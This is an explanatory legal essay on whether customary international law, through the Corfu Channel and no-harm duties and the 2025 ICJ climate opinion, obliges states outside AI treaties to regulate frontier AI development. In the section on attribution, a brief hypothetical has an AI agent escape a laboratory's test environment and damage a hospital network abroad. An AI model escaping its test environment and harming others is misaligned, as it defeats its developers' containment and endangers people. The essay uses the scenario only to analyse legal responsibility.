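# Customary duties to prevent cross-border harm and AI development in states outside AI treaties

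## How customary law binds states that have signed no AI treaty

Customary international law is the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. It applies whether or not a state has signed a treaty, so it is a natural place to look for legal duties where treaty law is thin, as it is for artificial intelligence (AI). Custom may therefore determine what a state that has joined no AI treaty owes its neighbours when it hosts a company that trains a powerful model. A powerful model here means one at or near the frontier of capability whose failure or misuse could cause serious harm in several countries.

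Customary law most likely binds states outside AI treaties through two duties. The Corfu Channel duty, named after a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), requires a state not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The prevention duty, also called the no-harm rule, requires a state to take appropriate measures against significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. It is usually traced to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada.

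The Corfu Channel duty and the prevention duty overlap, but they cover different situations. The Corfu Channel duty applies when somebody is infringing another state's rights and the host state knows about it. It would cover a government that learned that customers of a local company were using the company's AI agents to attack a foreign power grid, and did nothing. The prevention duty can apply even when nobody is doing anything wrong. A company can train a model with every required permit and still create a risk of significant harm abroad ("significant" here means more than detectable, though not necessarily serious), and the state has to address that risk before the harm occurs. This difference matters a good deal for AI development because training a model is ordinarily lawful and any harm comes later.

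Both duties require due diligence, which means reasonable efforts in the circumstances. A state does not breach them merely because harm occurs.

### Treaties stop at their parties

Under article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that governs how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. If a hundred states agreed to license every large training run, a non-party state would have no obligations under that agreement. The same applies to the treaties on superintelligence that some campaigners have proposed.

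Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty rule can still bind a state outside the treaty if it is also a rule of customary law. Article 43 provides that withdrawing from a treaty does not impair any duty the state would have under international law anyway. A government that withdrew from a future AI treaty would no longer be subject to its reporting requirements and committees, but would still have a customary duty to prevent harm.

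The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970, but the Senate has never consented to ratification. The State Department nevertheless considers many of the convention's provisions to be customary law, according to a statement reproduced in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). The United States, which hosts several of the leading AI companies, therefore already accepts that rules in a treaty it never ratified can bind it as custom.

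### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, drafted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The organisation calls it the first legally binding international treaty in the field.

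As of October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database lists 20 states and the European Union as signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU has ratified it, depositing its ratification on 15 May 2026. The database gives no date of entry into force, even for the EU, so the convention is not yet in force for anyone. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel have signed but not ratified it. Signing creates an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but no duty to carry out its terms. China, India and South Korea are not listed. France and Germany have no entries of their own, but the EU declared that the convention will apply in the territories where the EU treaties apply.

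Even if all the missing states joined, the convention would give governments little guidance on training runs. According to the Council of Europe, it covers the use of AI by public authorities and private actors. It requires parties to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to give affected people information and a way to complain, and to keep open the possibility of banning certain applications. For private actors, a party may apply the convention's provisions directly or take other measures to the same end. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the provisions directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development, except where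 testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

That last exclusion matters most here because a full member could host the development of a very dangerous model, and the convention would barely apply until somebody tested or used it. The convention also mainly addresses how AI affects people's rights and institutions, rather than what states owe their neighbours.

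Under article 38, the treaty's rules could come to bind outsiders through custom. In the North Sea Continental Shelf judgment of 1969, the Court said that very widespread and representative participation in a convention might be enough for this, even without much passage of time, provided that the participants included the states whose interests were specially affected (passage reproduced in an ICJ case file, 2018). One ratification falls far short of that standard, so any customary duty on AI development has to come from another source.

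### How lawyers prove a customary rule

The standard method for identifying customary law comes from *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) by the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. The sixteen conclusions are guidance, not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2018 and annexed them to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2019). States had received the draft warmly. The United States called it "impressive", according to a Commission meeting record, which makes it awkward for the United States to dispute the method later.

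The test requires both a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law (opinio juris). States regularly roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is mere usage because nobody thinks the law requires it. A belief that something is the law, with no practice behind it, is "mere aspiration" in the Commission's words. An investigator must look for each element separately, although the same document can be evidence of both.

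A practice is "general" if it is widespread, representative and consistent. The ICJ has used the phrase "both extensive and virtually uniform". Not every state has to participate, and no minimum period applies, though the Commission adds that some time must pass, which rules out "instant custom". Violations don't necessarily invalidate a rule. If a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within it, the ICJ treats that defence as confirming the rule.

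A custom specifically about AI development would require a body of state practice on AI, and there has been little time for one to form. If the question is instead whether an existing duty, stated in general terms, covers AI as a new activity, state practice on AI is needed only to show whether states treat AI as falling under the duty or as an exception to it.

The International Law Commission gives each framing some support. It accepts that a rule can exist while states dispute its precise content, and it allows some deduction from more general rules. But deduction is only an aid, "to be employed with caution", and the test is always whether there is a general practice accepted as law. The Commission also cites the older Lotus judgment for the point that precedents count only if they are closely analogous. So anyone who applies precedents on river pollution to AI models has to show that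 the two are alike in the relevant ways.

**Specially affected states.** Some states' practice counts more than others'. The Commission says any assessment must consider how far the states most involved in an activity, or most likely to be concerned with the rule, have taken part in the practice. For a rule on foreign investment, it says, this means looking at both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. By the same reasoning, the specially affected states for AI are those that host frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, and those that stand to suffer the harm.

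The Commission says that the term "specially affected states" does not refer to a state's relative power. TWAILR's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* criticises the United States and the United Kingdom for reading it, particularly in the law of war, to mean that powerful states are specially affected by nearly everything. The journal article *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018) found that neither the ICJ nor scholars had ever developed the doctrine systematically, and concluded that a coherent version would give Global South states significant power over custom. On the Commission's reading, the two big AI host states have no formal veto over a rule on AI, but it would be hard to call a practice general if both openly rejected it.

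A state that doesn't react to a practice may be accepting it as lawful, but only if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The first condition requires that the state knew of the practice and had the time and ability to respond. The second is typically met when the practice affected the state's own interests or rights. With AI, either condition may not be met. Companies and governments keep much about their training runs secret, and a neighbouring state that doesn't know about a run accepts nothing by staying silent. Even a widely known run may not call for a protest if it hasn't yet hurt anyone. The absence of diplomatic complaints about AI training is therefore weak evidence that states consider it lawful to train without safeguards, and equally weak evidence that they consider it unlawful.

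A state's inaction can also count as practice, but only if it is deliberate. If a government has never considered whether to halt a dangerous project, its failure to halt one does not count.

Under the persistent objector rule, a state can escape a customary rule if it objected while the rule was forming. The objection must be clear, made known to other states, and maintained both before and after the rule emerges. The objector must prove all this. A state cannot escape by objecting after the rule exists, since there is, as the Commission puts it, "no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". Whether a state can still object to limits on its AI development therefore depends on whether the relevant rule is the existing prevention duty or a new one about AI. If the prevention duty became settled law before anyone trained a large model, a state that had never objected to it would gain nothing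 by rejecting it in 2026. If the relevant rule is instead a new one about AI, a state that objects now is still in time, and if a significant number of states object, the rule will not come into being for any state.

### When a company's act is the state's own

Private companies build many of the most powerful models, and international law does not normally treat a company's act as an act of the country where it has its offices. The legal test for when it does is called attribution. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include its legislature, ministries, courts, armed forces and provincial governments. It is also responsible for the acts of a person or body that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when that person or body acts in that capacity. The acts of private parties are attributed to the state if they act on its instructions or under its direction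 or control, as is conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Licensing a laboratory, taxing it or buying its products does not by itself meet any of these tests.

An AI agent might escape a private laboratory's test environment and wreck a hospital network in another country, without anyone in the host state's government having ordered or known of the test. A claim that the state attacked the hospital would fail because the break-in was not the state's act. The injured country could instead base its claim on the state's omissions. The state may have had no law on such tests, or had one but never sent an inspector, or a ministry may have received warnings and failed to act on them. These omissions are easy to attribute to the state because they are those of its own organs. The injured country must then show that a duty required the state to act and that its efforts fell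 short of due diligence.

This is why the two customary duties matter so much for AI. Without them, a government could mostly avoid claims from abroad when a private laboratory ran the project. If the government ran the project itself, for instance in a military laboratory, the agent's conduct would be far easier to attribute directly to the state.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The distinction between companies and states also matters for proving that a customary rule exists. A company's conduct neither creates nor expresses customary law. AI developers' promises to test their models before release are therefore not state practice, and they are relevant only to the extent that governments endorse or react to them.

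Court rulings are good evidence that the general duties exist, but a ruling about fumes or naval mines can't settle whether those duties apply to a data centre. Formally, rulings are a "subsidiary means" of determining custom, not a source of it, and their weight depends on how thoroughly the court examined state practice and how states received the decision. Texts by the International Law Commission carry particular weight because the Commission surveys state practice and takes comments from governments as it works, but their weight also depends most on how states receive the finished text.

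The clearest evidence of opinio juris is a public statement by a state that custom requires or forbids something. Governments have had longer to make such statements about cyberspace than about AI, and cyberspace is a close enough analogy to be worth examining. A government that calls a practice responsible or desirable has not called it obligatory, and it may have chosen the weaker word on purpose. Resolutions and declarations can't create custom by themselves, and governments often vote on them for political reasons, so the explanations they give around the vote can be better evidence of opinio juris than the vote itself.

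National AI laws are state practice, and how officials apply them may matter more than the text. They are weaker evidence that a state believes international law requires such rules, because most legislation comes from political choices. A statute that makes developers test their models may simply reflect what voters wanted. It would be much stronger evidence if the legislature had said that international law required it.

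Reactions to real incidents can supply both elements of customary law. A diplomatic protest that calls another state's conduct unlawful, for example, is both an act of state practice and a statement of legal belief. Practice is especially strong evidence when it requires a state to give something up. If a government shut down a profitable laboratory and said it did so because neighbouring states had a right to protection, that would be stronger evidence than many communiqués.

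Scholarship, like case law, is only a subsidiary means of determining customary law. It is useful for collecting practice and spotting where states diverge, but the Commission warns that writers do not always separate the law as it is from the law as they would like it to be. A scholar who argues that the prevention duty covers AI training could be describing existing law or proposing new law, and readers can find out which by checking the practice the scholar cites.

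## Court rulings on harm across borders, from Trail Smelter to the 2025 climate opinion

No international court has yet decided a dispute between states about AI. The rulings behind the Corfu Channel duty and the prevention duty concerned smelter fumes, sea mines, a pulp mill, a road beside a river and, most recently, greenhouse gases. They leave little doubt that both duties exist, but it is less clear whether the judges were describing a rule about pollution or a wider rule about what any state owes its neighbours. Most claims about AI development would depend on the wider rule.

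### Fumes and sea mines

From the 1920s, a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted along a valley into Washington State and damaged crops, trees and soil. The United States and Canada agreed in 1935 to put the matter to a tribunal with one American member, one Canadian and a neutral chairman. In 1938 the tribunal found that harm had occurred between 1932 and 1937 and ordered payment of $78,000, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties.

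The tribunal's 1941 decision, which lawyers still quote, dealt with future harm. It held that a state may not use its territory, or "permit the use of its territory", in a way that causes fumes to injure a neighbouring state or the people or property there. This rule applies only if the case has serious consequences and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The UN Environment Programme reproduces the passage in its summary. The tribunal also ordered the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington, imposed controls on its operation, and provided for compensation if the damage returned.

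The award is useful for AI because the polluter was a private company, and the word "permit" covered a government that let a company in its territory injure the neighbours. The rest of the holding is harder to use. It covers only fumes, requires serious consequences where later rulings require significant harm, and requires strong proof of an injury. A state worried about an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone could not meet that test. The tribunal also did not apply custom alone. Article IV of the 1935 agreement, reprinted in *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* (1941), told it to apply American law and practice as well as international law. The ICJ has nonetheless adopted the award as a starting point. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, published as the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court called it the first recognition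 of a duty to prevent environmental harm across borders.

The Corfu Channel case concerned mines at sea rather than pollution. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. Britain first went to the UN Security Council, and the case later came to the ICJ. The judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to the summary in the ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

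In the Corfu Channel case, the judges found that Albania had failed in its duty to tell shipping about the minefield and warn the approaching warships. They based this duty on "certain general and well-recognized principles", as quoted in the IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), rather than on a treaty, since the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines applied only in wartime. One of these principles was every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". For a state that has signed no AI treaty, this is probably the most important sentence in the older cases, because the judges found a binding duty without a treaty and worded it without any reference to ships, mines or pollution.

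The word "knowingly" makes the duty difficult to apply. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the Court inferred from circumstantial evidence that Albania must have known about them. A host government therefore cannot escape the duty just by denying that it knew. But the judgment does not clearly settle whether a government breaches the duty if it could have found out what a laboratory was doing but never asked, which may well be the usual situation with AI. Governments still disagree about how the duty applies to cyber operations.

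The Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines three weeks after the explosions, as UNEP notes. Albania's breach did not entitle Britain to enter Albanian waters and remove the danger itself.

### Looking before building

In 1996 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a sentence on the prevention duty in paragraph 29, the Court wrote that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. The Court quoted that sentence twice in the climate opinion.

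The Court went well beyond Trail Smelter, from fumes to the environment as a whole and from a neighbour's territory to places that belong to no state, such as the high seas. It also described the environment broadly, as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". That description might cover harm from an engineered pathogen, but probably not theft from a bank account. The sentence, however, sets no threshold of harm and provides no test for whether a state has done enough.

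The Court began to supply these details in a dispute over pulp mills. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes how Uruguay authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world in 2005, over Argentina's strenuous objections, on the river that forms the border between them. A 1975 treaty required the two countries to work through a joint river commission. The ICJ's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), states that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and the commission while it planned this mill and another, but not its substantive duty to protect the river. The Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence, as quoted in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010). The mill had been running for more than two years when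 the Court ruled.

The judgment's general statements of law have had more lasting influence than its result. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It must adopt suitable rules and oversee their enforcement. General international law, not just the river treaty, now requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. This is a study, done before work starts, of how a project could affect its surroundings.

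The Court left the content of that study to each state's own law. The judgment in the ICJ's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) records that both countries agreed an assessment was necessary. Agreement between two litigants is weak evidence of what other states accept, and the later rulings matter partly because they repeat the rule in cases where the parties agreed less readily.

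Five years later the Court decided two joined cases about the San Juan River, on the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had occupied Costa Rican territory, dug a channel there and dredged the river, while Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica had built along the bank. The ICJ's press release, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), reports that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty but that its dredging had breached no environmental duty. Costa Rica had breached its duty to carry out an impact assessment for the road but had not breached any substantive environmental duty.

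The judgment sets out the prevention duty as a series of steps, which the Court relied on again in the climate opinion. Before a project begins, the state must check whether it risks causing significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the countries that could be affected and consult them in good faith, where this is necessary to work out preventive measures. The Court also said that the principle behind impact assessment applies to proposed activities generally, not only to industrial ones. This answers one simple objection to applying it to AI, that a data centre running a training job isn't a factory.

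In both river disputes the Court found a procedural breach but no substantive environmental one. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, criticises that pattern in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). She writes that the Court had seemed to require actual harm before finding a breach of the prevention rule, which she thinks misreads a rule meant to prevent harm. That reading would also make the rule of little use against powerful AI until after a disaster. Before then, a neighbouring state could complain that no assessment had been done, but not that the safeguards were poor.

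### The climate opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. States and international organisations took part in record numbers, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). The Court answered on 23 July 2025, and the judges were unanimous on every formal conclusion.

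The Court first had to decide whether the prevention duty applied to climate change. Most participants said it did. Others argued that the duty covered only direct cross-border harm, the kind the Court had dealt with before, and not climate change, because it is cumulative and global. The Court rejected that argument in paragraph 134 of the climate opinion. It relied on its 1996 statement about areas beyond national control and concluded that the duty also protects the climate system.

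The Court applied a duty that participants generally accepted to a problem that some of them said lay outside it, without looking for a separate custom on greenhouse gases with its own practice and opinio juris. This is the best available authority for treating AI as a new activity under an old rule. Extending the duty to greenhouse gases was a fairly short step, though, because the Court's 1996 statement of the duty already covered the global environment, and extending it to software would be a longer one.

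The Court also clarified that a risk of significant harm triggers the duty, even where no harm has occurred. Whether such a risk exists depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm combined, and a state must consider the long term as well. The more probable or serious the harm, the more a state must do to prevent it. A small chance of an enormous disaster, which is how many people describe the danger from AI, could therefore trigger the duty, although the Court set no minimum probability.

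The Court added that, under the general law of state responsibility, an act can be wrongful "whether the act causes harm or not". It also said that a failure to take appropriate action may itself be wrongful. Brunnée reads these statements as clearing up the confusion from the river cases. On her reading, a state breaches the prevention duty when its measures are inadequate for the risk. If the duty covers AI, a government that let a company train a very dangerous model with no oversight could already be in breach during the training. Compensation would still require damage and a causal link.

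In paragraph 428 of the climate opinion, the Court said that when a state fails to regulate private emitters with due diligence, the wrongful act is the state's own failure. Some participants had argued that emissions by private actors are not attributable to states, but the Court said that question doesn't arise. The same reasoning would apply to a state's failure to regulate an AI laboratory.

### What due diligence involves

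The Court said due diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, and these must cover private operators as well as public ones. The state must also actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm could be. The Court expects it to use readily available technology where that would deal with the risk. International standards, which need not be binding, help to set the level of care.

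The Court also expects more from a country with a developed economy and strong institutions than from one without them, and expects more as a country grows richer. Limited means can excuse a poor state that can't obtain or act on the relevant science, but they are not a general exemption. This complicates matters less for AI than for climate, because the states that host the leading AI developers have substantial resources.

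The climate opinion's rule on impact assessment is broader and looser than the one in the river cases. The Court described the requirement as one expression of a more general rule that states must assess risks to the environment. Because emissions come from so many sources, a state may assess many of them together through a general procedure. It should still assess particularly significant projects individually, using the best available science. Due diligence still includes notifying and consulting other states where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The Court also said that whether a risk exists, and how each element applies, should be determined objectively, so a host government's statement that it is satisfied is not enough.

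For climate change, the Court called the standard of due diligence "stringent". It explained in paragraphs 137 and 138 that the risk of significant harm to the climate is indisputably established, urgent and faced by every state. The same standard doesn't automatically apply to other risks, and someone who wanted a stringent one for AI would have to show that the evidence of risk justified it.

The Court held that states should not delay prevention because of scientific uncertainty. It agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This makes the precautionary principle part of the standard of care, at least for the environment. If the same standard applied to AI, a government could not cite expert disagreement to defend doing nothing, though it could still defend doing less than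 it must do about climate change.

The Court recognised a second customary duty, to cooperate in protecting the environment. Under the climate opinion, states need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action. They have some freedom in how they cut emissions, but the Court said they can't use it to present their efforts as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny.

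### States outside the climate treaties

The Court found that the climate treaties do not displace general custom. Some participants had argued that the treaties do so as special rules, and that older, vaguer duties should not upset these careful compromises. But a special rule excludes a general one only if the two actually conflict or the parties intended the exclusion, and the Court found neither. The prevention duty therefore still binds states whether or not they have joined the treaties.

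Foster notes in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that customary law on climate change binds the United States even after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. This example is especially relevant to AI because the United States is also one of the two main hosts of frontier AI development.

In paragraphs 314 and 315 of the climate opinion, the Court then explained how treaty and custom relate for a state that is not a party to the climate treaties. These paragraphs are the closest any ruling comes to the situation of a state outside an AI treaty. If a party complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties, this suggests that it also substantially complies with its customary duties. A non-party has the same customary duties, and may in certain instances be considered to fulfill them if it cooperates with the treaty parties in a way equivalent to a party.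 If it doesn't cooperate in this way, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its conduct conforms to custom.

Paragraph 315 of the 2025 climate opinion could change how a case goes. Under it, a state outside the climate treaties that refuses to cooperate has to show that its own conduct is adequate. In Pulp Mills, Argentina lost the substantive part of its case because the record did not show that Uruguay had lacked diligence. When one country's ministries and companies hold most of the relevant information, as with AI training, the party that carries the burden of proof may well lose.

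The Court did not say that treaty targets bind a non-party, or that staying out of the treaties is itself unlawful. A state could reject every climate treaty and still win its case by proving that it had done enough in its own way. The Court's reason for the burden also depends on facts about climate. It said that the customary duties of non-parties find expression, "at least in part", in the general practice of states that follow the treaties. In other words, so many states follow them that their conduct helps to show what custom requires.

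AI has no treaty like that, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. A court would have no body of treaty practice to compare with the conduct of a non-party state that hosts AI development, so there is no good basis yet for shifting the burden of proof to that state. The complaining state would probably have to prove its case in the usual way.

Paragraph 315 suggests that if a large majority of states joined a treaty on dangerous training runs and carried it out, a holdout would have to explain itself. This may be the most useful part of the opinion for people who want such a treaty. But the argument would be weaker if the United States and China, whose laboratories matter most, both stayed out, because a court might then hesitate to call the members' practice general.

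### Who may complain

The Court held in paragraph 440 that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole, which makes them obligations erga omnes. Any state may therefore complain of a breach, even if it has suffered no damage. According to Brunnée, the Court had never before said this about preventing harm to the environment beyond national borders, and she thinks it follows that all the obligations in the prevention rule are also owed erga omnes.

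An uninjured state can ask for the breach to stop, for assurances that it won't happen again, and for reparation to those who suffered. Unlike an injured state, it can't claim reparation for itself. ASIL's *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change* says the finding invites all states to seek reparation, but for uninjured states this is true only if the reparation goes to those who suffered.

The Court's reason was that all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Electricity grids and hospital networks aren't commons, so if an AI agent in one country damages one in another, the natural claimant is the country that was hit. A model that could help start a pandemic, or that its developer might lose control of, would put every state at risk, and a court might find a common interest there. But the Court didn't say in its climate opinion whether a danger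 to every state is enough to create a common interest when no shared resource is involved.

### How far the precedent carries

An advisory opinion does not bind anyone by itself, and China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, described the climate opinion as non-binding. Judgments bind only the parties to the case, so Pulp Mills doesn't bind the United States or China, the main AI host countries, either. For states that were not parties, both kinds of ruling are only evidence of custom. The climate opinion is stronger evidence because it was unanimous and participation was very wide. It is weaker as a survey of state practice, because the Court relied mainly on its own earlier rulings and the participants' general agreement to establish that the prevention duty exists.

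The scientific evidence is a bigger obstacle to applying the opinion to AI. The Court treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as comprehensive and authoritative statements of the best available science. It used them to establish that a risk of significant harm exists, and they were much of the reason for a stringent standard. AI has no scientific body with comparable standing among governments, and experts still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A court could rely on "plausible indications" instead, and by 2026 there were plenty of incidents to discuss, but the evidence would be much more contested.

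Causation may be easier to establish for AI harm than for climate change. Climate change results from every country's emissions over many decades, and the Court accepted that the causal link to any one state is more tenuous than with a local source of pollution. If investigators can establish which AI model caused a harm, they might trace it to one developer in one country, much as the damage in Trail Smelter was traced to a single smelter.

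All of this assumes that the prevention duty covers AI harm. On one reading, the environmental rulings apply a general duty not to let activities at home injure other states. Supporters of that reading can point to Trail Smelter, where the tribunal spoke of injury to "the properties or persons" in the neighbouring country and did not mention the environment. They can also point to paragraph 133 of the climate opinion, which refers to "the general nature of the no harm principle from which the Court derived" the environmental duty, and cites Corfu Channel. If the Court derived an environmental duty from a general principle, that principle presumably still exists and could support other duties. But the phrase appears in a summary of what most participants had argued, so it is unclear whether the Court was stating its own view.

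Other passages in the opinion give a little support to a duty that covers more than environmental harm. In paragraph 272, the Court included Corfu Channel, a case about mines, in its history of the environmental duty. In paragraph 440, it referred to "the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm" without adding "to the environment", though the sentence as a whole is about the climate system. The Court also used its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia to explain due diligence, but it borrowed only the standard of care, because the duty to prevent genocide in that case came from the Genocide Convention.

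On the narrower reading, these rules cover only the environment. Since 1996 the Court has nearly always used the word "environment" when stating the prevention duty, including in its formal conclusions in 2025. Its extension of the duty to climate change stayed within that limit. The judges also said that a court cannot anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down, and they declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle because states had not accepted that it operates directly between them without a treaty. Judges that cautious about a familiar environmental principle might hesitate to create a prevention duty for software.

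Under the narrower reading, a state would have to stop a company's fumes from killing crops across the border, but could let the same company's software shut down the crops' irrigation system, so long as the state didn't know that anyone was infringing its neighbour's rights. It's hard to find a principle that explains the difference, so the general reading seems the more convincing account of these cases. But custom depends on what states accept as law, and the odd result of the narrower reading doesn't prove that they have accepted the general one. None of these rulings applies the prevention duty to harm that is neither environmental nor physical. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, which cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, take the duty further than the judges have.

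The wording of the Corfu Channel duty doesn't limit it to environmental harm. If a government knows that somebody is using AI systems on its territory to violate another state's rights, the 1949 judgment already gives the injured state a respectable claim. The judgment is much less useful against a government that merely permits a risky training run.

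## The International Law Commission's texts and the kinds of AI harm they cover

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) is the most detailed written version of the prevention duty. The articles protect people and property as well as the environment, so if they reflect custom, they would cover some of the worst harms AI might cause. But they cover only harm that comes about physically, which excludes some AI harms and makes others hard to classify.

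### A draft treaty that states never adopted

The UN General Assembly created the Commission to promote the codification of international law and its "progressive development", according to the *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) of the UN Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee. Codification means writing down rules that states already accept, and progressive development means proposing rules they might want. The Commission cannot legislate in either role. A draft often contains both kinds of rules, so anyone who cites it as evidence of custom has to work out which parts describe existing law.

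The central duty is the best-supported part of the 2001 articles. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. In support, the International Law Commission cited Trail Smelter, two UN declarations and the ICJ's 1996 opinion. It also cited state practice: after the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for its own lack of due diligence in regulating the pharmaceutical industry. Governments seldom admit fault over a private company's conduct, so the Swiss acknowledgement is better evidence than a declaration, though it is a single case and again concerns pollution.

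States' reception of the articles was muted. The Commission had written them as a treaty, with a preamble that opens "The States Parties", but the General Assembly merely took note of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). Pemmaraju was the Commission's Special Rapporteur (the member who drafts and reports on a topic) when it completed the text. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists "None" under treaties based on the articles. The Assembly also took note of the 2018 conclusions on custom, which states had praised, so taking note is not a rejection. But states had fourteen years to turn the articles into binding law and did not, so it would be a mistake to treat every clause as something they have accepted.

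### What the articles cover

The articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit. Training a model is ordinarily lawful, so it meets this condition. The International Law Commission chose this scope so that a threatened state could demand precautions without first showing that the activity was illegal. A host state that takes too few precautions breaches its duty, but the activity itself remains lawful. The threatened state has a right to be consulted but cannot veto the activity.

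The articles do not mention AI or any other specific activity. The Commission considered listing activities but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date. It also thought that, outside a few fields such as nuclear power and outer space, risk depends mainly on how and where people carry out an activity. A court that followed this approach would examine a particular model and its safeguards instead of asking whether AI in general is hazardous.

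The duties fall on the "state of origin", where people plan or carry out the activity. If several states could claim jurisdiction, the state where the activity takes place has priority. For example, if an American company trains a model in a Gulf data centre, the Gulf state has duties under the articles, even if its officials know little about what the computers are doing. The United States may well have duties too, since the company plans the work there.

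Developing countries raised much the same worry while the Commission was drafting. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal, India, where the US company Union Carbide controlled the chemical plant. Pemmaraju describes a proposal to presume that a state knows about the risks on its territory unless evidence shows otherwise, but this did not satisfy those countries. The final articles contain no such presumption. Under them, a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it must keep taking steps to identify dangerous activities on its territory.

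Under article 2, a risk of significant harm includes both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Probability and magnitude are considered together, as in the climate opinion, so a very low probability of significant but not disastrous harm does not qualify. The International Law Commission gave no figures.

The Commission defined risk objectively, as the possible harm that a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen. A developer or government therefore can't excuse itself by saying it underestimated the danger. But if no informed observer could have foreseen the harm, there was no risk in the legal sense, even if disaster followed. The definition includes no rule for cases where informed observers disagree, as they do about AI.

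An activity can also come under the articles after it has started. The Commission's example is a reservoir considered safe until an earthquake makes it dangerous or scientists discover a weakness in its structure. Similarly, a model that seemed harmless on release could come under the articles if researchers later found a dangerous capability its developer had missed. The host state would then have to act on the new information, which may be difficult if the developer has already published the model for anyone to download.

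The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something such as health, industry, property or agriculture, and it must be measurable by objective standards. The two countries need not share a border. These conditions raise few problems when applied to AI, unlike the physical requirement.

### Why the harm has to be physical

Article 1 covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that it included this limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. A central bank that raises interest rates, for example, can put people out of work in other countries, and without some limit the articles might have required it to assess that harm and consult foreign governments first.

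On its own, the requirement would exclude few of the AI harms that people worry about most, but under the commentary the connection between the activity and its consequences must also be "of a very specific type". The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality. The Commission gave the example of a stockpile of weapons. Storing weapons does not entail that anyone will fire them in a war, so the articles do not cover that danger. They may cover the danger that the weapons blow up in storage, because this comes from the explosive material itself.

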